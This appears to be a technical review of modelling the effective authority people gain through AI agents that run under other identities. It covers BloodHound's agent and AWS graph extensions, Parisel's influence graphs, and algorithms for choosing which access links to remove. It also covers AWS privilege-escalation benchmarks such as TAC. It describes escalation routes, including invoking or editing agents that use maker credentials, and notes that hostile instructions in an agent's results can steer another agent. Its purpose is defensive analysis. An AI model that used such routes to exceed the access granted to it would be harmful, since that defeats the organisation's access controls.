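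Some links between workflow steps confer no access. SpecterOps' GitHub graph has one edge for a job that calls a reusable workflow and another for a job that must wait for another job to finish, and it marks the waiting edge as "ordering only". A diagram of an agent system may contain many such arrows, and copying them all into the graph as access would show access paths that do not exist.

### What Ana and Ben gain from Mara's agent

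This example shows how much the choice of edge matters. Ana has 8 permissions and may invoke an agent that acts as Mara. Mara has 40 permissions, none of which Ana has. The agent's tools expose 6 operations, and Mara may perform 5 of them. The sixth fails because the downstream system checks Mara's permissions and she lacks the one it requires. Ana's effective authority is therefore 8 + 5 = 13 permissions.

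Ben also has 8 permissions, all different from Mara's, and he can edit the agent. By adding tools that use Mara's existing connections, he can reach 22 of her permissions, including the 5 that the agent already exposes. His effective authority is 8 + 22 = 30. Mara's other 18 permissions are for systems the agent isn't connected to.

A plain "acts as" edge passes on everything Mara may do, so Ana and Ben each have 48 permissions, compared with 8 without the edge.

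| | No edge | Plain edge | Edge that carries the operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who may invoke the agent | 8 | 48 | 13 |
| Ben, who may edit the agent | 8 | 48 | 30 |

The plain edge credits Ana with 35 permissions that she cannot use. It also hides the difference between her and Ben, whose access to the agent deserves more attention. If Mara changed jobs and gained 10 more permissions, the plain edge would raise Ana's total to 58. Her real total would rise by at most one, and only if the new permissions allowed the sixth operation.

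Ana may also use a second agent, which has on-behalf-of access, so her total stays at 13. A plain edge from this agent to its maker would always be wrong.

### The BloodHound extension for Microsoft's agents

On 28 July 2026, SpecterOps announced an extension for Microsoft's agents in the paid edition of BloodHound. The extension was then in preview (Kohler, *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, 2026). It adds agents to the existing graph of Entra and Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. An agent identity in Entra is also a service principal, so the extension links the two nodes. A path can then continue from the agent to the roles and resources already in the graph.

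According to Shamir, the extension covers four areas:

- In Entra Agent ID, it models blueprints, agent identities and the people who own or administer them.
- In Copilot Studio, it models agents, their owners, the people who may invoke them, the use of maker credentials, and the connections and flows that agents use.
- In Power Automate, it models flows, their connections and the other flows they call.
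- In Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers who build agents, it models projects and the roles that people have over a whole account.

The edge most relevant to effective authority is AZAgent_ActsAs, which leads from an agent to the identity it uses. BloodHound creates it only when the collected data confirm that the agent uses a credential mode other than on-behalf-of access. If an agent has on-behalf-of access, an edge to its maker would show a path that nobody could follow. Shamir explains that no interface cleanly lists some of the relevant settings. When the data are inconclusive, SpecterOps prefers to leave the edge out.

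In the example, if the credential mode were unconfirmed, the graph would show Ana with 8 permissions when she has 13. This could happen often. BeyondTrust found that Copilot Studio often selects maker credentials by default when someone sets up a tool, so there is little reason to assume on-behalf-of access when the mode is unknown. An administrator who sees no path from Ana to Mara would also need to know whether BloodHound ruled one out or lacked the data to check.

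Shamir lists several relations that the extension does not yet create, including connection sharing, access from a connection to an identity, and the right to run a flow without editing it. Without a link from the connection to an identity, a path that enters a flow can show which connection the flow uses but cannot continue to the account behind it. Without run-only access, the graph leaves out people who may start a flow directly. Foundry agents, their identities and their links to other agents were still under development.

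Shamir's account of AZAgent_ActsAs focuses on which identity the agent uses and what that identity can reach. A path based on this gives an upper limit on what someone like Ana can do, because she can use only the operations that the agent exposes. The path still shows that her access to the agent deserves a closer look, and an analyst can then compare the agent's tools with Mara's permissions.

### Roles and trust in AWS

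SpecterOps' counterpart for AWS, announced the same day, evaluates more of the rules before it draws an edge. A role's trust policy lists who may take on the role. *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (SpecterOps, 2026) notes that a policy that trusts a whole account can in practice trust every identity in it, including those created later. The extension also shows roles that trust outside companies, but at launch it did not cover Bedrock, Amazon's service for building applications on AI models.

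A trust policy alone gives nobody access, because the person assuming the role also needs their own permission to assume it. SpecterOps' free tool records the trust policy as an edge that searches do not follow, and adds a separate, traversable edge only when both the policy and the permission are in place. The same distinction would be useful for agents. The graph could record that a connection belongs to Mara as information, and add a traversable edge only where an agent exposes an operation that uses the connection.

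Other AWS policies can take permissions away. In one of SpecterOps' examples, a software deployment role appears to have the right to assign a powerful role to a new function and so gain that role's access. However, a separate policy called a permissions boundary limits what the deployment role can do, and it excludes this right. A reviewer who read only the role's own policy would wrongly conclude that the escalation is possible. SpecterOps (2026) contrasts evaluating all the policies at once with looking for known dangerous combinations of permissions, as some tools do.

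The evaluation is practical on a large scale. In one run, SpecterOps' free tool processed an organisation with over 500 AWS accounts in about 15 minutes and produced roughly 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges. AWS policies are written in a documented language that software can evaluate offline. Agent platforms that do not expose their credential settings would have to do so before they could be analysed as thoroughly.

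### Treating every channel as influence in both directions

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to uncertain links between agents. It assumes that any two agents that can communicate may influence each other, even when one only delegates tasks and the other only carries them out. The results that the second agent returns may contain mistakes or hostile instructions that change what the first agent does next.

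The nodes in Parisel's influence graph are agents, and each agent has a set of permitted actions. If agent U can write to a resource that agent V can read, there is a possible link from U to V. If the two can communicate directly, there is a possible link in both directions. The graph keeps a link only if it reaches a threshold, θ, which the organisation chooses.

The quantity compared with θ is a distance in the organisation's structure. All resources belong to a tree, with the whole organisation at depth 0, its divisions at depth 1, and so on. For actions a and b on different resources,

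d(a, b) = F · 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Actions on the same resource have distance 0. Each extra level of depth divides the distance by 4, so sensitivity can at most double a distance but can never outweigh a level of the tree.

For two agents that communicate directly, Parisel takes the largest distance between any action of one and any action of the other. For agents linked through a shared resource, Parisel compares only the first agent's write actions with the second agent's read actions. If both links exist, Φ(U → V) is the larger of the two values. The influence graph contains an edge from U to V when the agents have at least one of these links and Φ(U → V) ≥ θ.

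In Parisel's worked example, Finance and Engineering are both parts of Operations, which is at depth 1. For two highly sensitive resources, with F = 1.75, the distance is 1.75 · 2^−3 = 0.21875, and Parisel sets θ to this value. The graph includes an edge from an agent that can write wire transfers in Finance to one that can read a release manifest in Engineering, because the two agents also share a queue. It leaves out a link between two agents whose relevant actions all fall within one Finance team, where the distance is only about 0.014.

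An agent's "effective autonomy" is the union of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach in this graph. This resembles effective authority, but each edge passes on everything the next agent may do, just as the plain edge did with Mara's permissions. Parisel calls the result a conservative abstraction that does not show that an agent could command the others. The graph has no nodes for people, so to compute Ana's effective authority, an analyst would have to add a node for her and edges to the agents she may invoke.

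#### The test for combinations of permissions

Parisel also tests whether pairs of agents have permissions that are dangerous together. Some actions approve things and others access them, and the organisation has to list which approvals unlock which resources. A pair of agents U and V fails the test under any of three conditions:

- U can approve access that V can use, and U can influence V. Parisel calls this authorisation composition.
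- U can approve access that V can use, and V can influence U. Parisel calls this decision manipulation, because the agent that wants access can affect the decision to grant it.
- U can influence V, and their combined reach includes two areas that the organisation wants to keep apart, such as production systems and financial controls.

In the example of decision manipulation, one agent requests a release and writes the evidence for its review. A second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to approve the release. Neither agent has unusually broad permissions, but the requester can shape the evidence used to judge its own request. A path search for anyone with full control of the release might not report this, because no single agent has that control.

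A system satisfies Parisel's criterion of "least autonomy" if no pair fails this test, every edge is on a list of approved links, and no agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a limit the organisation sets separately from θ.

#### What each approach gains and loses

Parisel's approach can catch influence that a graph of invocations leaves out. Suppose a finance agent calls a research agent and reads its reply. A "calls" edge leads only from the finance agent to the research agent. But if Ben is allowed to edit the research agent, he can change the reply and may be able to steer the finance agent, which is a good reason to include a return edge from the research agent to the finance agent. The case for that edge is much weaker for Ana if she can only ask the research agent questions in a separate session that leaves nothing for the finance agent to read.

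Two-way edges make every agent appear powerful. Suppose a coordinating agent with no actions of its own can call 20 specialist agents, each with 10 different actions. If edges run only in the direction of the calls, the coordinator reaches 200 actions and each specialist reaches 10. If every edge also runs the other way and meets the threshold, each specialist reaches all 200. The graph can then no longer show which specialist to review first, although a reviewer might reasonably decide to add controls at the coordinator.

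The threshold reduces this problem but can also remove real paths. Suppose agent A can influence agent B in the same team, and B can influence agent C in a distant division. If the distance between A's actions and B's is below θ, the graph drops the edge from A to B, and A's effective autonomy no longer includes C. Similarly, payroll and the help desk could belong to the same department, so the distance between their agents would be small even if the link gives a clerk access to salaries. For effective authority, θ should therefore be 0, which keeps every meeting. An analyst can then use the distances to decide what to review first.

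Parisel leaves testing the threshold and the rate of false alarms on a real organisation to future work. Shamir does not report how many real paths the BloodHound extension leaves out. So far, the argument for each approach depends on which error does more harm. A team that removes access automatically will want only confirmed edges, because a false one could interrupt somebody's work. If a team must show that nobody outside personnel can read payroll, it needs the uncertain edges too, because a graph of only confirmed edges cannot rule out other paths.

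The graph can include both confirmed and possible edges. A BloodHound data collector for Microsoft SQL Server marks six kinds of edge as "possible (not guaranteed)", according to documentation on the software package directory pkg.go.dev. Searches follow these edges by default, but users can switch them off. An analyst could label agent edges in the same way and run the calculation twice. If nobody could confirm the credential mode of Mara's agent, Ana would have 8 permissions with confirmed edges only and 13 with possible edges included. The real figure lies between the two as long as each edge carries the right operations and the graph contains every possible edge.

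### Approvals, time limits and permissions that only work together

A simple edge is either present or absent, but many real permissions depend on conditions such as a colleague's approval, the date or another permission.

Human approval limits a person's effective authority only if someone else has to give it. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation before it issues a refund. If the clerk who requested the refund can also confirm it, the confirmation may prevent model mistakes, but the clerk can still cause the refund. If a manager must confirm it, the refund is outside the clerk's effective authority unless the clerk can also cause the approval, for example through another agent that acts as the manager. An analyst can therefore model the approval as a second permission that the refund requires.

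Many software teams forbid changes to their main code until a colleague has reviewed them. SpecterOps' GitHub extension for BloodHound evaluates such rules, and the list of people who may bypass them, before it draws a "can write" edge to a branch of the code. The edge is simple to search, but it describes the rules as they stood when the tool collected the data. The extension computes another edge for people who can edit the rules, because they could remove the review requirement.

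Time limits cause a graph to miss real paths and include impossible ones. Entra lets administrators make a person eligible for a role, which they can then activate for a limited period. SpecterOps' *AZHasRole* uses one edge for active assignments, including temporary ones, and another for eligibility. A search that followed only active assignments would miss what an eligible person could do after activating the role. Heat-ray avoided similar gaps by treating every login as recurring.

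When edges have start and end dates, their order can matter. If Ana's right to invoke Mara's agent ends in June and the agent gains access to payroll in July, Ana never has a path to payroll. If Ben may edit the agent until the end of June, a change he makes that month could still be in place in July and affect what the agent does with payroll. All the edges on an invocation path must be active when the person uses it, but the effect of an edit can outlast the right to make it. Parisel's model leaves out time, conditional approvals and delays in removing access, and Parisel acknowledges that it may overstate or understate risk as a result.

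Some conditions cannot be known until a request arrives, such as the user's network address or whether they used a second factor to sign in. SpecterOps' AWS tool marks these conditions as "unknown" rather than true or false. When a condition is unknown, the tool keeps a permission but ignores a prohibition, and it attaches the conditions to the edge so that a person can inspect them. For agents, SpecterOps does the opposite and draws no edge if the credential mode is unknown. The AWS tool also makes an exception for encryption keys and draws no edge if it could not collect the key's policy. An organisation that combines these graphs would need to know which rule applied to each edge before comparing the number of paths in AWS with the number through agents.

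Permissions that work only in combination are harder for path searches to handle. In AWS, the rights to create a role, attach a policy to a role and take on a role may each achieve little alone, but someone with all three can become administrator of the account. An ordinary search follows one edge at a time and does not check whether the person also has the other two permissions. SpecterOps' tool looks for the combination in advance, draws a single edge to the account and stores the permissions that justify it as properties of that edge.

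The fixed-point calculation can handle such cases with one more rule. Let S be a set of identity and action pairs that together make action β possible under identity j:

3. Whenever X contains every pair in S, add (j, β).

The procedure still ends, because this rule too only adds pairs. The rule also covers necessary permissions that reach the person by different routes. Ana might have one herself and gain another through Mara's agent, so neither woman's list of permissions would contain the full combination. Somebody still has to specify which combinations matter, because the calculation cannot find one that nobody has described.

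Separation of duties means that no one person may carry out two steps when one is meant to be a check on the other. Agents can undermine it without breaking any rule the software enforces. Suppose a finance system requires different accounts to create a supplier and approve its invoices. Ana may create suppliers, and an agent that uses Mara's account may approve invoices. If Ana creates a supplier and then asks the agent to approve one of its invoices, the system records her account for the first step and Mara's for the second, so the check succeeds even though Ana caused both steps.

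Conversely, if Ana and Ben each use the agent for one of the two steps, the system records Mara's account for both and may reject a transaction that two people handled properly.

After computing effective authority, an analyst can look for the first problem by checking whether any person's set contains both actions. For Ana, the test is whether {create supplier, approve invoice} ⊆ E(Ana). Testing each account separately could miss the problem, since neither Ana's account nor Mara's need have both permissions. Parisel applies a related check to agents and reports any single agent that has both an approval and the access that approval unlocks. To find Ana's case, the check has to start from the person and include the agents she can invoke. A positive result may still be harmless if the finance system limits which invoices the agent can approve, so the graph must record that limit as part of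 the operation the agent exposes.

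## What large directory graphs show about path explosion

A program can compute effective authority without listing every attack path, and this takes far less work than listing them. This matters in a large company, which may have thousands of employees and agents. SpecterOps' *The State of Attack Path Management*, which draws on data from the company's paid product, puts the number of potential attack paths at 22 million for an organisation with 10,000 identities.

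### Finding one path, finding everything and listing every path

To decide whether a person has any path to payroll, a program starts at the person, follows each edge and marks the nodes it visits so that it never explores one twice. It stops when it reaches payroll or runs out of new nodes. In a graph with n nodes and m edges, the time grows at worst in proportion to n + m, as with the take-grant test.

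To find everything the person can reach, the program runs the same search but doesn't stop at payroll. The worst case is still n + m. Searching separately for each of p people takes time proportional to at most p · (n + m).

Listing every path takes at least one step per path, and the number of paths can grow exponentially. Suppose a company has five layers of ten agents. A person may invoke any agent in the first layer, each agent can call every agent in the next layer, and each agent in the last layer can read payroll. There are 10 edges from the person, 4 · 10 · 10 = 400 between the layers and 10 to payroll, for a total of 420. Each path goes through one of the ten agents in each layer, so there are 10^5 = 100,000 paths. A sixth layer would add 100 edges and bring the number of paths to a million.

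Counting paths takes much less computation than listing them if the graph has no cycles. The doctoral thesis *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) counts the paths from a node by adding up the counts for the nodes it leads to. Each agent in the last layer has 1 path to payroll, each agent in the layer before has 10, and so on back to the person, who has 100,000. The method fails when agents can call each other in a loop, because a path could then go round the loop any number of times.

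SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) explains path explosion with cities joined by roads. If every city has a road to every other, there are 6 routes that visit each of three cities once, and 3,628,800 that visit each of ten cities once. From one given city to another, the ten-city map has 109,601 routes that visit no city twice. The map has only 90 one-way roads, and a search that needs only one route would find the direct road immediately.

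SpecterOps also states that attack paths multiply exponentially as identities increase, but growth appears slower in its own figures. It reports more than 5 million paths for about 1,000 employees and a current ratio of five identities per employee. At that ratio, doubling the identities from 5,000 to 10,000 multiplies the paths by about 4.4, while the number of pairs of identities grows about fourfold. This comparison is weak evidence because it relies on only two averages, and SpecterOps does not explain whether two routes between the same pair count as one path or two.

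The fixed-point calculation of effective authority is also a search, but it has to record the identity under which each agent runs. An agent with maker credentials always runs as the same identity, so it needs only one node. An agent with on-behalf-of access may need a node for every identity that can call it. If the person and 50 different makers could each be the caller of every agent in the layered example, the program would need 51 copies of the graph, with 51 · 420 = 21,420 edges, which a computer can search almost instantly.

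### Why shared agents swamp a list of findings

Suppose 1,000 people may invoke a single agent, through which they gain 200 permissions that none of them had. The graph needs 1,000 + 200 = 1,200 edges, but there are 1,000 · 200 = 200,000 pairs of a person and a permission. Computing these pairs is easy because each person's search follows 201 edges, or 201,000 for everybody. But a reviewer who spent one minute on each pair would need more than 3,300 hours.

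The length of the list is also a poor guide to how much needs fixing. Switching the agent to on-behalf-of access removes all 200,000 pairs at once. The layered example produces only one pair, the person and payroll, but breaking it requires removing at least ten edges.

Reporting causes is therefore better than reporting pairs. For the shared agent, the report could use a single finding to show that 1,000 people gain these 200 permissions because the agent runs as a personnel officer. The reviewer can then decide whether the agent needs all 200 permissions and whether all 1,000 people need access to it.

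### Merging cycles and grouping people

Agents that call each other in loops can greatly increase the number of paths, but they can also simplify the search. Suppose each of 30 agents can cause any of the others to run, directly or through a chain of calls. Anyone who can invoke one of them can then cause all 30 to run, so a program can replace them with a single node that has all their permissions. Standard algorithms find every such set of agents in time proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges in the graph.

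The merged graph has no cycles, so the program can work backwards from the permissions, compute once what each node reaches, and reuse the result for everyone who can invoke that node. If some agents have on-behalf-of access, the program should merge agent-identity pairs instead of whole agents, because the same agent may do different things for different callers. An analyst still needs the original graph to decide which link in a cycle to remove.

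People who may invoke the same agents can also share a node, because they gain the same permissions through those agents, whatever other permissions they have. If 1,000 people have only 12 different sets of agents, 12 searches are enough. This works well when makers share agents with existing groups, such as departments. If makers share with individuals by name, there could be as many sets as people. Separation-of-duties checks must still run for each person, because they depend partly on that person's own permissions.

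### How many users have a path to Tier Zero

In company directories, most users seem to have some path to an important target. Atkinson (2025), in *From Access to Attack Paths*, puts the average at 70% of non-privileged users. His targets include administrator accounts and business-critical systems, so they are broader than Tier Zero. For Tier Zero alone, SpecterOps' *BloodHound Enterprise Data Sheet* (2025) gives a similar average of over 70% of users in an Active Directory domain.

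Both figures come from one vendor, SpecterOps. Atkinson is its chief technology officer, and his article is a sponsored story. He appears to draw on organisations that use BloodHound Enterprise, all of which had at least one such path, but he does not say how many organisations there were or how much they varied. Companies that buy a product for removing attack paths may not be typical, and SpecterOps benefits if the problem looks large.

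Atkinson concludes that an attacker who tricks a random user has a seven in ten chance of compromising the whole enterprise. This doesn't follow, because an attacker with a path can still fail at a step or be noticed, and taking control of one business-critical system doesn't compromise the whole enterprise.

The high share is plausible, because a single link can give everyone a path. SpecterOps describes networks in which the group of all users had administrator rights on every workstation, in some cases for years, without anybody noticing. Links between systems can have a similar effect. When BloodHound started including accounts synchronised between Active Directory and Entra, environments "with no path to Domain Admin suddenly had many." An agent that is open to all staff and runs as a powerful identity could add paths in the same way.

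In a company of 10,000 ordinary users, 70% is 7,000 people with a path. A report that only shows whether each person has a path is then almost useless for deciding whom to look at first. Ranking people by their number of paths may not help much either, because many of the paths will share the same last steps. It makes more sense to rank those shared links, and to rank people by how sensitive their additional permissions are.

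The share can also fall quickly once somebody removes those links. According to SpecterOps, customers commonly cut Tier Zero exposure by more than 30% within a month.

### How choke-point scores work

BloodHound Enterprise gives each edge a choke-point score. The full method is not public, so Ngo describes it from a patent. For an edge from u to v, where v can reach Tier Zero, the score is the number of nodes that can reach u. Two free tools, GoodHound and PlumHound, instead count the shortest paths that cross the edge.

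These measures can rank edges in opposite orders. In the layered example, all paths have the same length, and 10,000 of them start with the edge from the person to one particular agent. With the shared agent, only 1,000 paths cross the edge to any one permission, one path for each person. Counting paths makes the first edge look ten times as important as the second, although 1,000 people depend on the second edge and only one depends on the first. The number of people is the better measure for effective authority.

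Removing an edge with a high score may not reduce anyone's access. If the shared agent has two connections to payroll, all 1,000 people can reach it through either one, so removing only one leaves everyone with access.

Guo and colleagues give a small example of how this misleads a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly removes whichever edge helps most next. Three starting points lead to a junction, and two routes lead from the junction to the target. The defender may remove two edges. Blocking one route out of the junction has no benefit while the other remains open, so the algorithm cuts off two starting points and leaves the third connected. Blocking both routes would have cut off all three. An analyst should therefore test combinations of removals as well as working down a ranked list.

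### Why the best set of removals is hard to find

Efficient algorithms can find the minimum cut, the smallest set of removals that separates one person from one target. The problem is harder if the organisation can make only a few changes and must choose the most useful ones.

Guo and colleagues studied this harder problem in December 2021. The defender removes up to b edges. The attacker, who can see which edges are gone, starts at a random point and takes the shortest remaining path to Domain Admin. In the experiments, each step succeeds 95% of the time, so a path of x steps succeeds with probability 0.95^x. The defender tries to minimise the attacker's average probability of success over all starting points.

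Choosing the best edges to remove is NP-hard even with one starting point, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. The value of removing one edge depends on which others are removed, so the defender cannot score each edge separately and take the best ones. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since there are about 4 · 10^19 ways to choose ten of the 420 edges in the layered example.

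It helps that attack paths in directories are usually short, perhaps only a few steps from an intern's account to the chief executive's. It also helps that directories resemble trees, because administrators tend to follow the organisation chart. Marketing and personnel, for example, form separate branches, with a few exceptions where one needs the other's data. In an exact tree, the greedy algorithm always finds the best solution.

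Short paths are not enough by themselves. Guo and colleagues proved that the problem stays hard even if the maximum path length is fixed and the budget is small. But they found an algorithm that is fast if there are also few starting points. It takes the shortest path from one of them and either removes an edge on that path or gives up on protecting that starting point, then repeats the choice with what is left. With paths of at most l edges and s starting points, its running time is

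O(l^b · C(b + s − 1, b) · n)

where C(b + s − 1, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from b + s − 1.

Another of their algorithms relies on the graph's resemblance to a tree. A tree with n nodes has n − 1 edges, so h = m − (n − 1) counts the extra edges in a graph with m edges. The algorithm runs in O(3^h · (h² + hl + bn)) time, which is manageable only when h is small. The largest graph in their experiments had 5,997 nodes and came from a generator made by the BloodHound team, because organisations treat their real graphs as sensitive.

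The layered example shows how differently these algorithms could perform on agents. It has one starting point and paths of six edges, and cutting off payroll takes ten removals. In the worst case, the first algorithm would consider 6^10, or about 60 million, combinations, which a computer can do. But the graph has 52 nodes and 420 edges, so h = 420 − 51 = 369, and the 3^h limit is about 10^176. Actual running times are often much shorter than these limits, but a method that works for a directory with thousands of nodes could still fail on 50 agents that all call each other freely.

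Grouping people also helps here. If 1,000 people get their access to an agent through one group, the algorithm can treat them as one starting point that counts 1,000 times.

### Results on graphs with up to 1.5 million edges

Ngo's thesis includes much larger graphs. One chapter, published as a short version in 2023 and in full in 2024, is about placing honeypots, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. An attacker who recognises honeypots will go around them, so placing one on a computer has the same effect as removing that computer from the graph.

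In each test, Ngo placed ten honeypots and drew 50 random starting points with a path to Domain Admin. Ngo used a general-purpose optimisation program to find the best placement and compared it with a greedy method. All the graphs were synthetic, but the two largest imitated a real university network, one at a tenth of its size and the other at full size.

| Nodes | Edges | Starting points still connected, best placement | Starting points still connected, greedy | Time for best placement |
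|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,624 | 6,955 | 67.0% | 68.2% | 0.12 s |
| 3,123 | 15,767 | 60.6% | 77.4% | 0.20 s |
| 5,997 | 18,795 | 35.4% | 54.2% | 0.09 s |
| 12,001 | 45,780 | 53.0% | 56.0% | 0.28 s |
| 13,834 | 94,878 | 98.4% | 98.4% | 1.29 s |
| 137,315 | 1,490,766 | 100% | 100% | not given |

Ngo proved that this problem is also hard in general, and attributed the short running times to the tree-like structure of directories. On the largest graph, the program took 15.3 seconds to handle a different attacker, who cannot recognise honeypots and picks a shortest path at random. This attacker still succeeded 60.2% of the time.

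The two graphs modelled on the university had so many alternative routes that ten honeypots hardly helped against an attacker who could see them. Quickly finding the best ten changes is of little use if no ten changes are enough. Ten is few for a network with 137,315 nodes, though, and more honeypots would presumably work better.

### Links that come and go

A directory graph also changes during the day as people log in and out, so one snapshot may miss an important link. Ngo tested how much this matters on a small synthetic graph in which each login was present half the time. An attacker who avoids honeypots succeeded 97.2% of the time against a plan based on one snapshot and 88.9% of the time against a plan based on 50. The lower rate matched the estimated optimum. The average computing time rose from 2 seconds to 95 seconds.

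Real logins are less random. Ngo also used 102 days of login records from an organisation with 270 users and 338 computers, and mapped them onto a synthetic directory. Logins were more frequent during working hours, and over 63% of the login edges had a pattern strongly correlated with at least one other edge's. A plan with ten honeypots, based on 1,000 snapshots from about the first ten days, held attackers to an average success rate of 5.83% over the following three months. It did worse when more people were logged in, and during one burst of connections between users and computers that were not in the earlier snapshots.

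Some paths don't appear in any single snapshot. An intruder can take over a computer on Monday, wait for an administrator to log in on Wednesday and continue from there, even if the link used on Monday is gone by then. An over-approximation like Heat-ray's, which keeps every login seen during the period, would include such paths. Ngo models the order of events directly in another chapter, but this takes much more computation. One of the methods ran out of memory on 5 of 12 test graphs, although the largest graphs had only about 12,000 nodes.

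Logins probably matter less for agents, because a maker's stored connection can keep working while she is away, which makes access through it steadier than access through a login. New agents are a bigger problem. Ngo keeps the set of nodes fixed because defenders usually add new ones themselves and know about them. That assumption fails in a company where any employee can build and share an agent.

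### When administrators refuse a removal

A calculation may recommend removing access that somebody needs. In the payroll case, taking away the personnel officer's right to read salaries would solve the problem but stop her doing her job. Guo and colleagues assume that the defender knows in advance which edges can be removed. Ngo points out that an administrator would have to check every edge by hand to find this out, and proposes two ways to reduce the number of checks.

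In the first, published in 2025, a program shows the administrator a complete path and asks which edge to remove. It then picks another path, and continues until none is left or it reaches a limit on the number of questions. Each edge e has a confidence score c(e), which reflects how likely it is that the edge can safely go. The model assumes that the administrator chooses edge e from path p with probability

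Pr(e | p) = c(e) / Σ c(e′)

where the sum runs over all the edges in the path.

For example, an administrator could block the clerk's path to payroll by changing who may use the agent, how the agent connects or what the officer may read. If these changes have scores of 2, 8 and 0, the administrator will choose the first with probability 20%, the second with probability 80% and never the third. In practice, a program could learn the scores from earlier decisions.

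The goal is to ask as few questions as possible on average. Ngo proved that finding the best order for the questions is at least as hard as computing the probability that a network with unreliable links stays connected, a problem with no known efficient solution. In tests on synthetic directories and one from a real organisation, a faster, approximate method gave the best results among the methods that could handle larger graphs.

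With enough questions, this approach always removes every path, assuming the administrator will give up one edge from each. If the business needs every edge in a path, no answer is acceptable. Earlier methods asked about one edge at a time and let the administrator refuse, so they could end with a path still open.

Ngo's other proposal also allows refusals, but it applies each decision to every edge with the same features. The program shows the administrator these features along with the edge. This seems well suited to agents, because an administrator could settle hundreds of cases by deciding once that agents open to all staff may not use maker credentials.

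### Which results should apply to agents

The computation needed to find everything a person can reach does not depend on the shape of the graph, so it should be as manageable for agents as for directories. Counting the people behind each link should also apply to agents, as long as each link passes on only the operations an agent exposes. Asking administrators about whole paths or groups of similar links should apply too, since many agents also do work that somebody relies on.

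The fast methods for choosing the best removals are less certain to work, because they depend on structure that agents may not have. Agents need not follow the organisation chart. A help-desk agent may serve every department, and a coordinating agent may call specialists from several. But if most of a company's agents stand alone with one connection each, paths would have only two or three steps, and choosing what to remove would be easier than in a directory.

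Guo and colleagues also merge all the top administrator accounts into a single target, as does Ngo. Effective authority has many targets, and a removal that protects payroll may not protect employment contracts or source code. SpecterOps has moved toward handling multiple targets with Privilege Zones, which lets customers draw boundaries around any systems they choose and look for paths that cross them. Each boundary may need its own removals.

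The measurements from Guo and colleagues, Ngo and SpecterOps all describe directories, so they cannot show which kind of agent graph is more common. An organisation could find out about its own agents with three quick counts: the number of edges in the graph beyond those of a tree, the size of the largest set of agents that can all call each other, and the number of different sets of agents its employees may invoke.

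## Benchmark tests of tracing permissions across identities

The directory studies mostly measured how well programs search a graph, and assumed the graph was correct. Researchers have tested that assumption more directly on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, by giving analysis tools configurations with known privilege escalations and counting how many the tools find. This is the closest thing to a controlled test for agents, because programs on AWS already run under roles that their callers don't have.

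People sign in to AWS as users, who can belong to groups. Policies are documents that list permissions, and administrators attach them to users, groups or roles. Virtual machines and Lambda functions usually run under a role. A user who cannot read a file may therefore be able to start a virtual machine whose role can read it. *Principal Mapper* (PMapper) is a free tool that checks which other identities a user could gain access to, and its documentation gives this case as an example of what the tool detects.

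The resemblance to agents is limited. Someone who can start a machine under a role can use everything the role permits, so they are closer to Ben, who can edit Mara's agent, than to Ana, who can only invoke it. The AWS benchmarks test whether a program finds the link between two identities, but hardly test whether it limits that link to the right operations.

### How TAC follows permissions

TAC, revised in 2026, detects privilege escalation, meaning ways for an identity to gain permissions that nobody assigned to it. Its developers manually reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations to find those that let permissions pass from one identity to another. They grouped the operations they found by the type of identity that permissions come from and the type that receives them, which gave 219 templates. The templates cover five categories of escalation, including delegating permissions, running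 code under another identity and taking over another identity's credentials.

TAC applies the templates to an organisation's configuration to build a permission flow graph. The graph records the identities, the possible flows between them, the permissions A(e) of each identity e, and which flows are on. TAC then takes an identity u that the organisation doesn't trust and a target permission l that u should not have, and repeats two rules:

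1. If the flow from x to y is on, add every permission in A(x) to A(y).
2. If u has a permission that can turn on a flow, turn that flow on.

It stops when neither rule changes anything, and reports an escalation if l is now in A(u). This is a fixed-point calculation like the one for effective authority, and it is guaranteed to end for the same reason.

The second rule matters because it changes the graph during the calculation. In the payroll case, the personnel officer had already connected the agent to her account. On AWS, the connection may not exist until somebody uses a permission to create it, for example by assigning a role to a new function. An analysis of existing connections alone would miss such a connection. Similarly, an agent's editor can open a new route by adding a tool.

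In TAC, only u's own permissions can turn on flows, so it assumes no help from other identities, just as a computation of effective authority assumes no help from colleagues.

The developers illustrate the method with a small configuration. The untrusted identity is a program, Service 1, which has the permission Perm 3. Role 1 has Perm 1 and Perm 2, and the target is Perm 1. At first, no permissions flow from Role 1 to Service 1. But Perm 3 can turn that flow on, so TAC applies the second rule. The first rule then gives Service 1 all of Role 1's permissions, including Perm 1, and TAC reports an escalation.

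As in the payroll case, separate reviews of Service 1 and Role 1 would list all these permissions without showing that Perm 3 can connect the two.

### Results against three older tools

TAC's developers compared it with PMapper, Pacu and Cloudsplaining, three free tools that also look for escalation on AWS. They used three sets of tasks:

- 500 synthetic tasks, which the language model gpt-5.4-mini generated from AWS documentation, earlier research and known examples. The developers checked every step of each escalation by hand.
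- 31 tasks from IAM Vulnerable, a public collection of deliberately flawed configurations that Seth Art created in 2021 at the security firm Bishop Fox. IAM stands for identity and access management, the part of AWS that controls permissions.
- 2 real configurations from a cloud security startup, each with an escalation path of at least five steps.

| Tasks | TAC | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
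|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 synthetic | 100% | 88% | 80% | 74% |
| 31 from IAM Vulnerable | 100% | 71% | 68% | 61% |
| 2 real | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All four tools finished most tasks within a second. On the more complex tasks, TAC took about as long as PMapper and was sometimes faster. TAC took less than 40 seconds on the larger real configuration, which had 251 identities, 2,826 permissions and 27,939 connections.

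Two real configurations are too few to estimate a detection rate. If TAC could find only half of such paths, it would still have a one in four chance of finding both. The synthetic tasks can't fully make up for this because they are simpler. They have 137 identities on average, compared with 204 in the real configurations, but the real configurations have about 15 times as many connections. The IAM Vulnerable tasks are smaller still, with an average of two identities and six connections.

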